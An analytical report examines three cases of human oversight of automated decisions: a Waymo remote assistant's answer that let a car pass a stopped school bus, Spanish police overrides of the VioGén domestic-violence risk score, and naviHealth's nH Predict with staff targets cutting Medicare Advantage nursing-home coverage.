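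A signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an American centre, and 250 milliseconds to or from one abroad. The whole exchange takes longer because the assistant has to look at the scene and answer. Waymo says the average exchange takes "a matter of seconds".

Senator Edward J. Markey had written to seven companies, and his office published its findings on 31 March. All seven refused to disclose how often their cars receive help. His office also criticised Waymo for being the only company with assistants overseas, and pointed out that no federal standards govern this work. Citing the Austin incident, it asked whether the assistant had an American licence and whether a slow connection had left the assistant with an outdated picture.

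Neither is a likely explanation for this answer. The assistant was in Michigan, and a delay of 150 milliseconds would hardly matter when the stop arms stayed out throughout the exchange. For delay to explain the answer, the picture would have had to be several seconds old, from before the bus driver put the arms out. The senator's office had a stronger point when it asked why the car followed the answer at all, since every company had assured the office that its software would ignore dangerous advice.

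### The recall and the other incidents

Waymo had recalled its software a month earlier because cars were driving past school buses. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, had opened an investigation in October 2025 after a media report from Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car that approached from a side street, stopped, and then drove around the front of the bus close to students who were getting off.

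Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the regulator, attributes such incidents to an interaction between two features. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 then changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were in its way and drove on to clear its path.

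Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo corrected all affected cars so that they gave staying stopped priority over keeping out of the way. It filed the recall, which covered 3,067 cars, on 10 December and linked the fault to 12 citations but no collisions. The filing does not mention remote assistants.

By 24 November, the Austin school district had counted 19 violations, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025). In this email, an NHTSA official asked Waymo whether it would stop operating at pick-up and drop-off times. The district had already asked for this, and Waymo refused. In one case, according to the district's letter, quoted in Government Technology, a car passed a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

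The violations continued after the correction. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by late January, Austin had counted 23 and Atlanta nine. Atlanta's count starts in May 2025, so it may include incidents from before the August software release, which that release cannot explain.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked. The agency said most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo finished installing the correction, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

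### Tracing one answer with STPA

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), a method for finding such problems before they cause harm. It treats safety as a control problem. An accident can happen even when every part works as designed, if the parts together let the system enter a dangerous state. The August release is an example, because keeping out of a bus's way is normally sensible.

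An STPA analyst starts from a loss that must not happen and looks for ways the system could produce it, whereas an accident investigator works backwards from an event. The answer "No" can illustrate STPA's four steps. The illustration is not a finding about Waymo, because the NTSB has not published what the assistant saw or what other answers the screen offered.

The analyst first names the *loss*, in this case the death or injury of a child near a school bus. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to the loss under bad enough conditions. Here the hazard is a car moving past a school bus while the bus's stop signals are active. On 12 January the hazard occurred without the loss, perhaps only because no child was crossing. The designers can turn the hazard into a rule to enforce: the car must stay stopped until the signals are off.

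The second step is to draw the *control structure*, which shows who or what can influence the car and what information each receives in return. A simple version has four levels:

| Controller | What it sends down | What it gets back |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Questions, recall requirements | Waymo's reports, complaints, news |
| Waymo's managers and engineers | Software, wording of questions, training, staffing | Audits, citations, records of incidents |
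| Remote assistant | An answer or suggested path | The car's question and images |
| Driving software | Steering, braking, acceleration | Sensor data |

Each controller acts on a *process model*, its picture of what is happening in the system it controls. If that picture is wrong, a careful person or correctly working software can still take a dangerous action. The remote assistant's picture of East Oltorf Street came entirely from a screen.

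Third, the analyst lists *unsafe control actions*. STPA gives four ways an action can be unsafe, and the table applies them to the assistant's answer and to the software's command to stay stopped.

| Type | Assistant's answer | Software's command to stay stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | No reply, if the car treats silence as permission | The car never stops for the bus |
| Given when it creates danger | "No" while the signals are active | The car stays on a railway crossing |
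| Too early or too late | "No" is correct when sent, but the signals come on before the car moves | The car brakes too late and stops beside the bus |
| Ended too soon or continued too long | Not applicable to a single word | The car sets off before the signals are off |

The fault described in Waymo's recall filing belongs in the bottom right-hand cell, because the car's own prediction made it set off too soon. On 12 January, a car also set off too soon after a remote assistant answered "No" while the signals were active. Correcting the prediction would not necessarily prevent a wrong answer from causing an early start.

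A remote assistant's failure to reply need not be dangerous. According to Interiano (2026) in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, his company's driverless trucks are supposed to respond by carrying out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

In the fourth step, the analyst looks for *loss scenarios*, the conditions that could lead to each unsafe action. At least four could matter here.

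The stop arms were on the side of the bus facing the Waymo, but three vehicles drove through the lane between the bus and the Waymo. One of them could have blocked the camera's view of the arms when the assistant looked. If the assistant saw a still picture, it could also have been taken between flashes of the lights. Waymo has treated the appearance of the signals as a problem for its software. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reported that the company met the school district in December to review data on "various light patterns and conditions".

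The question covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. A "No" could mean that it was another kind of bus, or that it was a school bus with its lights off. An assistant who could not see the signals might also choose "No" if the screen had no "I can't tell" option. The question did not mention that a "No" might cause the car to drive on. It would be safer to ask only whether any red light was flashing or any stop arm was out, and to keep the car stopped unless the assistant could clearly see that neither was.

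Time pressure may lead an assistant who handles one short request after another to answer from a first impression, especially if supervisors reward speed. An assistant who has just seen another vehicle drive past the bus might also conclude that the bus's signals are off.

The Waymo had stopped, so its software presumably had some evidence of a school bus with active signals, which conflicted with the remote assistant's "No". Whether the software should have accepted that answer depends on how strong the evidence was.

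Suppose that the software puts the chance of active signals at 90%, and that assistants answer this question correctly 98% of the time, whether the signals are on or off. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

(0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) ≈ 16%.

A car that drove on after every such answer would pass an active school bus about one time in six, even with very reliable assistants. If the software's initial estimate had been 50%, the same "No" would leave only a 2% chance that the bus was active. A second "No" from another assistant would reduce the 16% to about 0.4%, but only if the two made their mistakes independently. Two people looking at the same blocked picture would probably make the same mistake.

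Waymo says its software can reject advice. This is easier when the advice is a suggested path, because the software can compare the path with sensor data and reject it if it would hit a cyclist. An answer about what a scene means is harder to check, because the software requested it to resolve uncertainty about that scene.

Designers could forbid the car to pass until its own sensors confirm that the lights are off and the arms are folded. This would have kept the car in place on 12 January, but a car that mistook a parked bus for an active one might block the road, which can also be dangerous. A police officer responding to a mass shooting in Austin had to leave the scene to move a stalled Waymo, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* (2026). A less rigid rule would let one assistant's "No" release the car only if the sensor evidence was weak, and would otherwise require a better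 view.

Investigators cannot use STPA to determine which of these scenarios occurred or how likely each one is; they need records for that. In December 2025, five weeks before the assistant answered "No", NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for some of the most relevant ones: the role of remote assistance around stopped buses, the criteria for letting a car proceed, how the company changes the assistants' interface, and video of any assistant's involvement in an incident.

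### How much "human error" can explain

The assistant's wrong answer helped cause the violation. Whether the assistant deserves blame depends on facts that nobody has published. The assistant would be at fault if they had a clear view of the flashing lights and clicked "No" without looking properly, but much less to blame if their view was blocked and they had no way to say so.

Even if the assistant in Michigan was careless, they had limited control. They could only answer a question that someone else had written, whereas Vasquez had a brake and a steering wheel. Waymo decided which images to show, which answers to offer and how much weight the software should give those answers. It can also correct these choices for the whole fleet. If it only retrained one assistant, the same mistake by another assistant would have the same effect.

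The car had correctly stopped and then moved again after a person made a mistake, whereas people are usually kept involved to catch the system's mistakes. "Human error" describes that step accurately but does not explain why one wrong word was enough for the car to start moving again.

When the managers decided to keep the cars running during school hours, they had much more time and information than the assistant had. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, asks what criteria a company should use to withdraw its cars once it has proof that they are breaking such a rule. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he points out that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses. He adds that a human driver with dozens of these violations would probably have lost their licence.

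Waymo says its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week, and do so more safely than people. Its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News that Austin had recorded more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers passing school buses. Five other vehicles also committed this violation on 12 January. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record is perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. A proper comparison requires knowing how often each group meets a stopped bus, so NHTSA asked Waymo for that count for every car.

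Even with a better average safety record, Waymo would still be responsible for a known and repeated fault. The company knew about at least 19 reported violations when it turned down the district's request, and it could have suspended the service for a few hours a day while it checked that the correction worked. Its refusal left children exposed to further mistakes by the software and the remote assistants. Waymo would be responsible for that refusal even if the NTSB eventually finds that the assistant in Novi was careless.

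## Police overrides of a domestic-violence risk score in Spain

On 11 January 2022, Lobna Hemid told police near Madrid that her husband had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. An officer entered answers to 35 questions about the case, and software classified her as at low risk of another attack. The police could have raised that level but left it unchanged. Seven weeks later, her husband stabbed her to death.

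Spain's Interior Ministry launched the software, VioGén, in July 2007, and police use it everywhere in the country except Catalonia and the Basque Country. By January 2025, they had made more than 7.1 million assessments with it, according to the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which contains the ministry's current rules for the system. A Spanish officer supplies the answers and decides whether the resulting risk level is high enough, whereas the remote assistant in Michigan could only answer a question from a car.

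### The form, the score and the protection

VioGén estimates how likely a man is to attack the same woman again. The officer who takes her report fills in a form called the VPR (*Valoración Policial del Riesgo*, or police risk assessment). The 2019 version had 35 indicators, such as whether the man had used a weapon, whether his violence had escalated in the past six months, and whether the woman had told him she wanted to leave.

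Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), a report by an organisation that audits algorithms, explains the calculation. Each indicator *i* has a fixed weight *b*ᵢ, based mainly on how strongly it predicted further violence in past cases. The score is

*R* = Σ *b*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

where *x*ᵢ is 1 if the indicator is present and 0 if it is not. In the version before 2019, the score could in theory reach 77. Up to 9.4, the risk was "unappreciated", which English-language reports usually translate as "negligible". Low risk went up to 21.9, medium to 34.7 and high to 45.3, and anything above that was extreme. A woman who scored 21 was at low risk and one who scored 23 was at medium risk, so a single answer could decide whether police kept an eye on her home.

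The ministry had not disclosed the exact weights by August 2025, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Spain* (2025). *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (Catanzaro, 2020) reports that a second calculation, added in 2019, estimates the risk that the man will kill the woman and can raise her risk level automatically.

The designers chose the cut-offs to miss few repeat attacks and to keep the number of women at each level in line with available resources. Eticas goes too far in concluding that VioGén gives only as many "extreme" scores as the police can afford, and that funding cuts directly reduce women's chances of protection. The cut-offs are fixed, so they do not move with each year's budget, and the number of women at medium risk or above rose from about 3,000 in 2015 to almost 9,000 in 2021. But because the designers considered resources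 when they set the cut-offs, they were also deciding how much danger a woman could be in without getting close police protection.

Each level obliges the police to take certain measures, in addition to those for the levels below. These are the main ones under the 2025 rules:

| Level | Police measures | Next routine reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Emergency numbers, safety advice, contact by phone or in person | Within 60 days if a court order is in force, otherwise 90 |
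| Medium | Occasional checks at her home, workplace and children's school; an escort to court if needed | Within 30 days |
| High | Frequent, random monitoring of the man's movements; a request to prosecutors for an electronic tag | Within 7 days |
| Extreme | Permanent protection in person; intensive monitoring of the man | Within 72 hours |

### The officer's choices

Officers influence the risk level before they see it. They decide how to ask about humiliation or sexual violence, how long to listen, and whether to talk to the neighbours. They must then record what they learn as "yes", "no" or "don't know". The score adds up the dangers recorded as present, so a beating that the woman is too frightened to mention presumably doesn't raise it.

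In a 2024 New York Times investigation, which The Star republished, a woman called Luz said she had repeatedly received a low score because she was afraid and ashamed to tell everything to village officers, some of whom she knew. Her risk level rose to extreme, with round-the-clock protection, only after she worked with a specialised lawyer.

Once the software has assigned a level, the officer can raise it but not lower it. Eticas describes this rule in the old system, and the 2025 rules keep it for both first assessments and reassessments. However, officers may fill in the form again as they learn more, for up to 72 hours, until they send their report to the judge. New answers could move the level in either direction, so how officers fill in the form may matter more than their power to override.

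Raising the level also creates work, because the extra measures are compulsory. A police union told the New York Times that some officers are each responsible for more than 100 women, and a commander in Seville said about 20 new cases arrive every day. This workload can discourage officers from overriding the score, even if no manager objects.

### Lobna Hemid's seven weeks

Hemid had never before reported her husband, Bouthaer el Banaisati. She told the police that he regularly punched and kicked her. They noted in their report that she was tired and wanted to end the interview and go home. Neighbours had heard her screams, and administrators at her children's school had seen signs of trouble, but the police interviewed neither group, according to The Star.

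El Banaisati spent that night in custody and was released the next day. A few days later, Hemid obtained a restraining order. Family and friends said that he largely ignored it, moved into a flat less than 500 metres away and kept threatening her. Her brother-in-law, Jesús Melguizo, asked her public lawyer for help. He said the lawyer replied that the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score". El Banaisati killed Hemid, who was 32, the day before she was due in court to file for divorce, and then killed himself.

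The low score left Hemid without close protection. If Melguizo is right, it also became a reason not to respond to new threats. The rules at the time required a reassessment after a new incident, but it is unclear whether the police knew that her husband was ignoring the order. Routine reassessments of low-risk cases took place every 60 days, and she died after about 50.

The police have not released her form. If the officer left out violence she had described, the officer is mostly at fault for the low score. If the answers were complete and the score was still low, the weights were the main problem, although an officer who had heard about regular beatings could have raised the risk level.

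### What judges did with the score

The police include VioGén's report in the file they send to the judge. The Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' official guide, *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020* (2020), describes the assessment as an aid to professionals' decisions and says it never proves the reported facts. Judges can still use the assessment when deciding how much danger a woman faces.

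In 2016, Stefany González Escarraman, 26, went to the police near Seville after her husband punched her in the face and choked her. They interviewed her for about five hours, and VioGén rated her risk as negligible. The next day a judge refused her a restraining order, citing the score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband stabbed her to death about a month later.

In 2018, a psychologist whom Catanzaro calls Itziar P. went to police in Castellón with recordings of her husband's threats, including "We will all end up dead and me in jail". The police rated the risk as low. A judge then refused to stop him from seeing their two young daughters, partly because of that rating, and seven months later he killed both girls. The score estimated the risk to their mother, so it was weak evidence about the children even if it was accurate. The 2019 version added a warning for children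 at risk.

Both judges had other reasons, and Hemid got a restraining order despite her low score. These cases show that a low score can contribute to a refusal, but not how often it does. Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, argues that the score anchors judges' thinking and that they cannot examine the method behind it. This is plausible, but her evidence is about police officers' habits, not judges' decisions. Measuring the effect on judges requires comparing similar cases with and without a score, for example in a randomised trial.

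### The 95% figure and the women who died

Police leave VioGén's risk level unchanged in about 95% of cases. Eticas and Catanzaro both take this figure from a 2014 study, which Eticas attributes to Zurita Bayona. Officials gave the New York Times the same figure a decade later, after the ministry had replaced the form. It is unclear whether they had a new count or were repeating the old one.

Eticas treats the 95% acceptance rate as a sign that VioGén is in practice an automated system, but as with the bank's loan officer, an acceptance rate proves little by itself. Eticas also cites an observation that officers depended more on the score when the pandemic increased their workload. This is better evidence of over-reliance, because there is no obvious reason why the scores would have become more accurate then.

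If officers raised the level in 5% of all 7.1 million assessments, they did so about 355,000 times. To judge these overrides, researchers would need to know how many of the women were in more danger than the software had estimated, and how many other women in that position did not have their level raised. Data on later attacks would only partly settle this, because when an officer raises a woman's level and nobody attacks her, the override may have been a false alarm or the protection may have worked.

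The other figures come from The Star:

| Figure | Origin |
|---|---|
| 247 of 990 women killed by a current or former partner already had a VioGén score | Interior Ministry, 2007 to 2024 |
| 55 of 98 women in reviewed homicides had a negligible or low score | New York Times analysis of judicial reports from 2010 to 2022 |
| 8% of women at negligible risk and 14% at low risk reported further harm | Interior Ministry, reported in 2024 |

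The other 743 women were not in the system because nobody had reported the violence to the police. The ministry declined to disclose the scores of the 247, so the newspaper could analyse only the 98 whose scores appeared in judicial reports. Of those 98, 55 (56%) had low scores. Sanz Gallardo mistakenly writes that the 55 were out of all 247, which would be 22%.

Women at the two lowest risk levels, who had received the least protection, accounted for 56% of the reviewed deaths. But these levels also held between 87% and 94% of active cases in each year from 2015 to 2021, according to Eticas' figures. If 87% of the women accounted for 56% of the deaths, the remaining 13% accounted for 44%, which would make women at the higher levels about five times as likely to die, despite having more protection. This estimate is rough because the deaths cover a longer period and women's levels change over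 time. It suggests that VioGén separates higher from lower risk to some extent.

The repeat-harm rates are also in the expected order, but 14%, or one woman in seven, is high for a level called "low". The rates include only harm that women reported. Without the rates for the higher levels, it is unclear how well the system separates women in great danger from the rest.

Killings are especially hard to predict because they are rare. The designers reported that their homicide scale correctly flagged 84% of the cases that ended in a killing, but also wrongly flagged 40% of the others. About 3 in every 10,000 women who report violence are later killed, according to the ministry's figures. At those rates, the scale would flag about 4,000 of every 10,000 women, two or three of whom would later be killed, and the police could not protect all 4,000 permanently.

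### Eticas' audit without access

Eticas asked the ministry for information in 2018 and got a meeting only after a member of Congress helped. It offered to audit VioGén confidentially and for free. Officials welcomed the offer but never accepted it, and they did not give Eticas the data the designers had used to build and test the system.

Eticas therefore carried out an *adversarial audit*, which examines a system's effects without access to its code or internal data. Working with the Ana Bella Foundation, an organisation of women who have survived domestic violence, it interviewed 31 women who had been through VioGén between 2019 and 2021. It also questioned seven lawyers and two representatives of the foundation.

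Over 80% of the women described problems with the questionnaire. One had an anxiety attack during it and went to hospital. Another said that police in one city had refused her complaint and told her to go back to her country. She got a risk score only because she then went to police in another city, who treated her well. VioGén rated her risk as high.

According to the full report, 35% of the women had never learned their risk level. But Eticas' shorter summary, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, gives 35% as the share who did know. Eticas acknowledges that its sample does not represent all women in the system. It found the women through a survivors' network, whose members may have had worse or better experiences than others.

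Eticas also used public court records of women killed by partners or former partners between 2009 and 2019. In the regions covered by VioGén, 126 of these women had previously reported violence. Eticas counted the 71 without a protection order as cases the system had missed. But the records contained no risk scores, and judges grant protection orders. Hemid would have counted as correctly identified under this method, because she had a restraining order despite her low score.

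The same problem affects the audit's finding that VioGén systematically gave lower scores to murdered women without children. Only 6 of 21 such women had received protection, compared with 48 of 100 mothers. The gap may reflect judges' decisions, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Eticas itself writes that researchers should repeat the analysis on the original database, but only the ministry can give them access.

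VioGén's designers and the ministry have defended the system mainly in answers to journalists. Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who has long advised the programme, told Catanzaro that its predictions of new assaults are a fairer test than its predictions of homicides. The ministry objects to judging VioGén by the scores of homicide victims because some died more than a year after their first assessment and others were killed by a different partner. Both are reasonable objections to counting every low score as a mistake. But the ministry has the dates and scores needed to remove such cases and publish the rest, and it has not done so.

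The ministry also calls it an "incontestable fact" that VioGén has reduced violence, because repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007. The system may well have contributed, but the police, the courts and the law also changed over those years. Eticas cites researchers who consider a control group impossible for legal, ethical and social reasons, so nobody knows how much of the fall VioGén caused.

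### What VioGén 2 changed

The ministry announced a new version, VioGén 2, in January 2025, and its new rules took effect on 30 June. Officials described it as a long-planned update, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

The most visible change is that the negligible level no longer exists. The ministry explained that some women whose risk was officially "unappreciated" had later suffered serious attacks. The lowest level is now "low", which may make it harder for an officer or a judge to treat a woman as safe. But protection at this level still consists mainly of advice and contact. If a woman has no court order, the police may wait up to 90 days to reassess her, up from 60 days at the old "low" level.

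*Instrucción 1/2025* tells officers to check what the woman says in her interview against other sources, such as witnesses and relatives, and to record as few "don't know" answers as possible. They must complete an assessment before she leaves the police station, and later tell her what her risk level is and which dangers matter most in her case. If a woman rated low risk obtains a court order, as Hemid did, the police must reassess her within 15 days of the first assessment. That reassessment would have given them a chance to find out that her husband was living nearby.

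The override has changed little. Officers still see the software's risk level first and can still only raise it. Ujué Agudo, a researcher who studies how AI influences human decisions, suggests in The Star that people should state their own decision before seeing the system's. Officers would then be less likely to anchor on the software's level, and there would be a record of their disagreements with it, which the ministry could compare with what later happened to the women.

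No evaluation of VioGén 2's results seems to be public yet. Any comparison with the old system will have to account for the removal of the "negligible" risk level. If all the women formerly at that level moved to "low", the repeat-harm rate at "low" would fall from 14% to about 11% without any of the women being safer, because the women joining the group had a rate of 8%.

### Who answers for a wrong score

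Under the 2025 rules, the police officer makes the final decision and may disagree with the software's score. An officer who accepts a bad score is therefore formally responsible for it. Agudo warns in The Star that the software then gets the credit for good outcomes, while the people monitoring it get the blame for bad ones.

This could turn the officer into a moral crumple zone. The ministry chose the questions, weights and cut-offs, and keeps the weights secret, so an officer cannot tell whether the score already reflects a particular danger. Still, officers hear the woman's story and can raise the risk level when it does not match the score. An officer who has time to ask further questions and ignores obvious signs of danger deserves blame, whatever the score.

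Escarraman's family won a verdict against the state in 2020, four years after her death, because it had failed to measure her risk adequately and to protect her sufficiently, according to The Star. The state ran the software, employed the officers and provided the protection, so it could be liable for the combined failure even if no single officer was mainly to blame.

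## Staff targets and an algorithm for nursing-home stays in the United States

More than 31 million Americans, mostly over 65, are insured through Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers run taxpayer-funded plans. When one of them leaves the hospital after a stroke or a broken hip, the insurer decides how long it will pay for a nursing home. Many insurers hand this work to naviHealth. UnitedHealth Group, the country's largest health insurer, bought naviHealth in May 2020. UnitedHealth renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

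naviHealth's software, nH Predict, estimates when each patient will be ready to leave. Staff could let patients stay longer, much as Spanish police officers could raise a risk level. But naviHealth also measured its staff on how closely patients' stays matched the estimates.

Much of the public evidence comes from four articles that Casey Ross and Bob Herman wrote in 2023 for STAT, a health news outlet, collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*. The articles draw on internal documents and interviews with current and former employees, nearly all anonymous. The rest of the evidence comes from a lawsuit, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, in which patients and their families accuse the company of letting software make decisions it had promised to leave to people.

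### From the estimate to the end of payment

A naviHealth *care coordinator*, such as a nurse or physical therapist, enters the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and abilities, for example how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon. nH Predict then compares the patient with similar people in a database of 6 million and estimates the length of stay and discharge date.

The database records how long earlier patients stayed, which may differ from how long they needed to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies algorithmic bias, told STAT that some people leave because they can't pay or have poor insurance, and the software learns from those departures too. naviHealth says the database includes other Medicare Advantage members, so some stays may be short because an insurer stopped paying. In 2023 the company could not cite any peer-reviewed study of the tool's accuracy.

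According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the coordinator then uses the estimate to help set a date for reviewing whether the patient still qualifies for payment. At the review, the coordinator collects the nursing home's records and can approve more days but cannot refuse them. Doubtful cases go to a *medical director*, a physician at naviHealth, who approves or denies further payment. After a denial, the patient gets a formal notice and has to leave, pay or appeal. About 1,500 coordinators review continuing stays, and naviHealth has about 122 medical directors.

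### Frances Walter's 17 days

Frances Walter, an 85-year-old who lived alone in Wisconsin, went to a nursing home in 2019 with a shattered left shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. The algorithm nH Predict estimated that she would be ready to leave in 16.6 days, and on the 17th day her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying.

Medical notes from that June record her pain at the top of the scale. Walter could not dress, go to the bathroom or push a walker without help. According to records that STAT obtained, naviHealth's assessments repeatedly mentioned the 16.6-day estimate. Two days before the insurer's denial, a naviHealth medical director cited it again while arguing that she had recovered enough to lose her coverage.

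Walter spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, to continue her treatment. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative", in a ruling quoted by STAT, and found that she was owed thousands of dollars for more than three weeks of care. She died shortly before Christmas 2022.

The medical director may have had other reasons for the denial, but the estimate was a poor reason because it was made near the start of her stay and could not show whether she had recovered two weeks later.

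Her case is weak evidence about UnitedHealth, which neither insured her nor owned naviHealth at the time. Dolores Millam, who broke her leg in 2020, had a UnitedHealthcare plan. She entered a nursing home on 3 August with a doctor's order to keep off the leg for at least six weeks. nH Predict estimated a stay of 15 days, and the insurer stopped paying a couple of days after that period ended, while staff were still moving her with a hoist. She went home in late October owing almost $40,000, and on 25 November a judge ruled that the insurer should pay in full. An outside organisation that reviews Medicare appeals had earlier sided with UnitedHealthcare, so people outside naviHealth could reach the same wrong conclusion.

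### The 3% and 1% targets

According to internal documents obtained by STAT, naviHealth told coordinators in 2022 to keep stays within 3% of the days that nH Predict had estimated, and reduced the margin to less than 1% for 2023. The target applied to a coordinator's patients as a group. If ten patients had estimates adding up to 100 days, they could stay about 101 days in total.

| Claim | Evidence in STAT | Company's response |
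|---|---|---|
| Targets of 3%, then under 1% | Internal documents; a named former coordinator, Amber Lynch | The 1% target is one of several measures and uses company-wide data |
| Staff who missed them risked discipline or dismissal | Lynch and other former coordinators | Supervisors look into the reasons and do not judge staff on this measure alone |
| Medical directors denied care against coordinators' advice | Internal messages from 2021; anonymous former staff | Directors must read all the records and apply Medicare's rules |
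| Patients who won appeals soon got new denials | A former coordinator; patients' families | An obstacle to discharge may have gone, or naviHealth may disagree with the appeal reviewer |

The company therefore disputes how much the 1% target mattered, but not that it existed. Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in spring 2023 for missing performance goals, including the 1% target, and for filing documents late. It had first put her on a performance plan. If her account is accurate, the target contributed to her dismissal, but it is unclear whether naviHealth would have fired her for missing that target alone.

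A 1% margin is very small for one person's caseload. A coordinator interviewed by STAT had 27 patients, one of whom had an estimate of 17 days. If all 27 had the same estimate, their stays would add up to 459 days, and the coordinator could exceed that total by fewer than five days. LeadingAge, an association of care providers, told the Senate about one patient who needed 16 more days of intravenous medicine after the predicted discharge date. That one patient would have put the coordinator over the margin unless others left early.

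Even a coordinator who judged every patient perfectly could miss the target by chance. Suppose the estimates are right on average, but patients' actual needs average 17 days with a standard deviation of eight. The total for 27 patients would have a standard deviation of about 42 days, or 9% of the expected total. Over a year, with perhaps 580 patients, the standard deviation would still be about 2%. A 1% margin makes more sense as a check on the whole company's forecasts than as a goal for one employee.

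The 2023 target also counted "short stays", including those cut short by a quick return to hospital. If naviHealth compared these stays with the full estimate, a patient who was expected to stay 17 days but went back to hospital after three would offset 14 extra days for other patients. Staff would then find the target easier to meet because a patient's recovery had gone wrong.

Managers also watched appeals. Lynch recalled a supervisor telling her that her number of appeals was high and asking whether she had found out why patients were appealing. One training document included a suggested reply to nurses who thought a discharge was unsafe: "Why would this patient be any different?" naviHealth said the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay.

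### UnitedHealth's reply, and how a target can still matter

UnitedHealth says that nH Predict guides care and that only physicians deny coverage. It says that the coordinators whose targets STAT reported cannot stop payment, and that medical directors train for eight to twelve weeks, apply Medicare's criteria to each patient's own records, and do not rely on nH Predict. According to the company, the tool helps families and nursing homes prepare for discharge, for instance by ordering safety equipment or arranging home care. The company adds that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly to control spending, and that regulators expect insurers to check whether care is necessary.

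This is a serious defence. Because a denial requires two people, one hurried coordinator cannot end a patient's coverage alone. Some patients do stay in nursing homes longer than they need to, and most would rather be at home. Several former employees also told STAT that the tool was useful and objected only to how managers applied it.

However, a target for coordinators can increase denials even if no physician becomes stricter. Payment ends when a coordinator refers a case and a medical director denies it. If *r* is the share of stays referred and *d* is the share of referrals denied, then

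share of stays ended = *r* × *d*.

Suppose medical directors deny 80% of referrals. If coordinators refer 30% of stays, payment ends for 24% of all stays. If coordinators refer 60% to meet their target, payment ends for 48%, although the medical directors deny the same proportion of referrals.

If physicians review cases carefully, *d* should fall as *r* rises, because the additional referrals would include more patients who clearly need to stay. If *d* remained at 80%, the physicians might be following the referrals rather than judging the patients, or coordinators might previously have approved too many days. naviHealth told STAT that it did not know its denial rates.

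Medical directors also depend on files that coordinators assemble. In 2021, staff complained that one director kept overturning their recommendations to continue care. A supervisor replied that the director "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". naviHealth said it was unaware of this complaint. Karl Sandin, a rehabilitation doctor in California, said the company's physicians typically had little information about his patients. But he often persuaded them to approve care in rehabilitation hospitals.

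The timing of reviews could also matter. Former employees said they had to schedule reviews so that patients could leave on the exact day nH Predict had estimated, whereas UnitedHealth says coordinators set the schedule using their clinical judgement. If a review is scheduled to match the estimated date, the estimate would determine when the patient has to justify staying, and payment may end that day even if the physician never looks at the estimate.

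An employer can therefore largely determine the outcome even when both reviewers are formally free to decide. A coordinator who approves more days worsens her figures, but referring the case does her no harm and leaves the unpleasant decision to someone else. The medical director can approve the stay, but may have less time and information than the coordinator. A physician who denies care without reading the notes deserves blame, as do managers who penalise coordinators for approving medically necessary days.

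### What Medicare requires

Medicare covers a nursing-home stay if, among other things, the patient needs daily skilled nursing or rehabilitation and can, in practice, get it only as an inpatient. The patient does not have to be improving, because care that maintains someone's condition can also qualify.

In *Fox v. Bowen* (1987), a judge ruled that patients have a right to an individual assessment of their need for daily physical therapy, and that reviewers cannot use unauthorised blanket rules to deny claims. Since January 2024, regulations have explicitly required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions on each patient's circumstances, rather than on an algorithm that does not account for them. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal agency in charge, told STAT that insurers may use software to predict a length of stay but may not end payment based on that prediction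 alone. A qualified clinician must reassess the patient first.

A clinician who glances at the file and accepts the estimate may technically meet this requirement. The same problem arises in European law when decisions rely on a score. Toby Edelman, a lawyer at the Center for Medicare Advocacy, argues that tying performance goals to an algorithm violates *Fox v. Bowen*. naviHealth replies that its physicians assess every patient individually. If they do, a target for coordinators may be lawful, even though it discourages the coordinators, who handle each case first, from using individual judgement themselves.

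### Which claims survived in *Lokken*

The plaintiffs sued on 14 November 2023 and want to represent all UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage members who allegedly lost benefits because of nH Predict. They allege that the company used the tool in place of physicians and that some patients suffered worse injuries or died after losing care.

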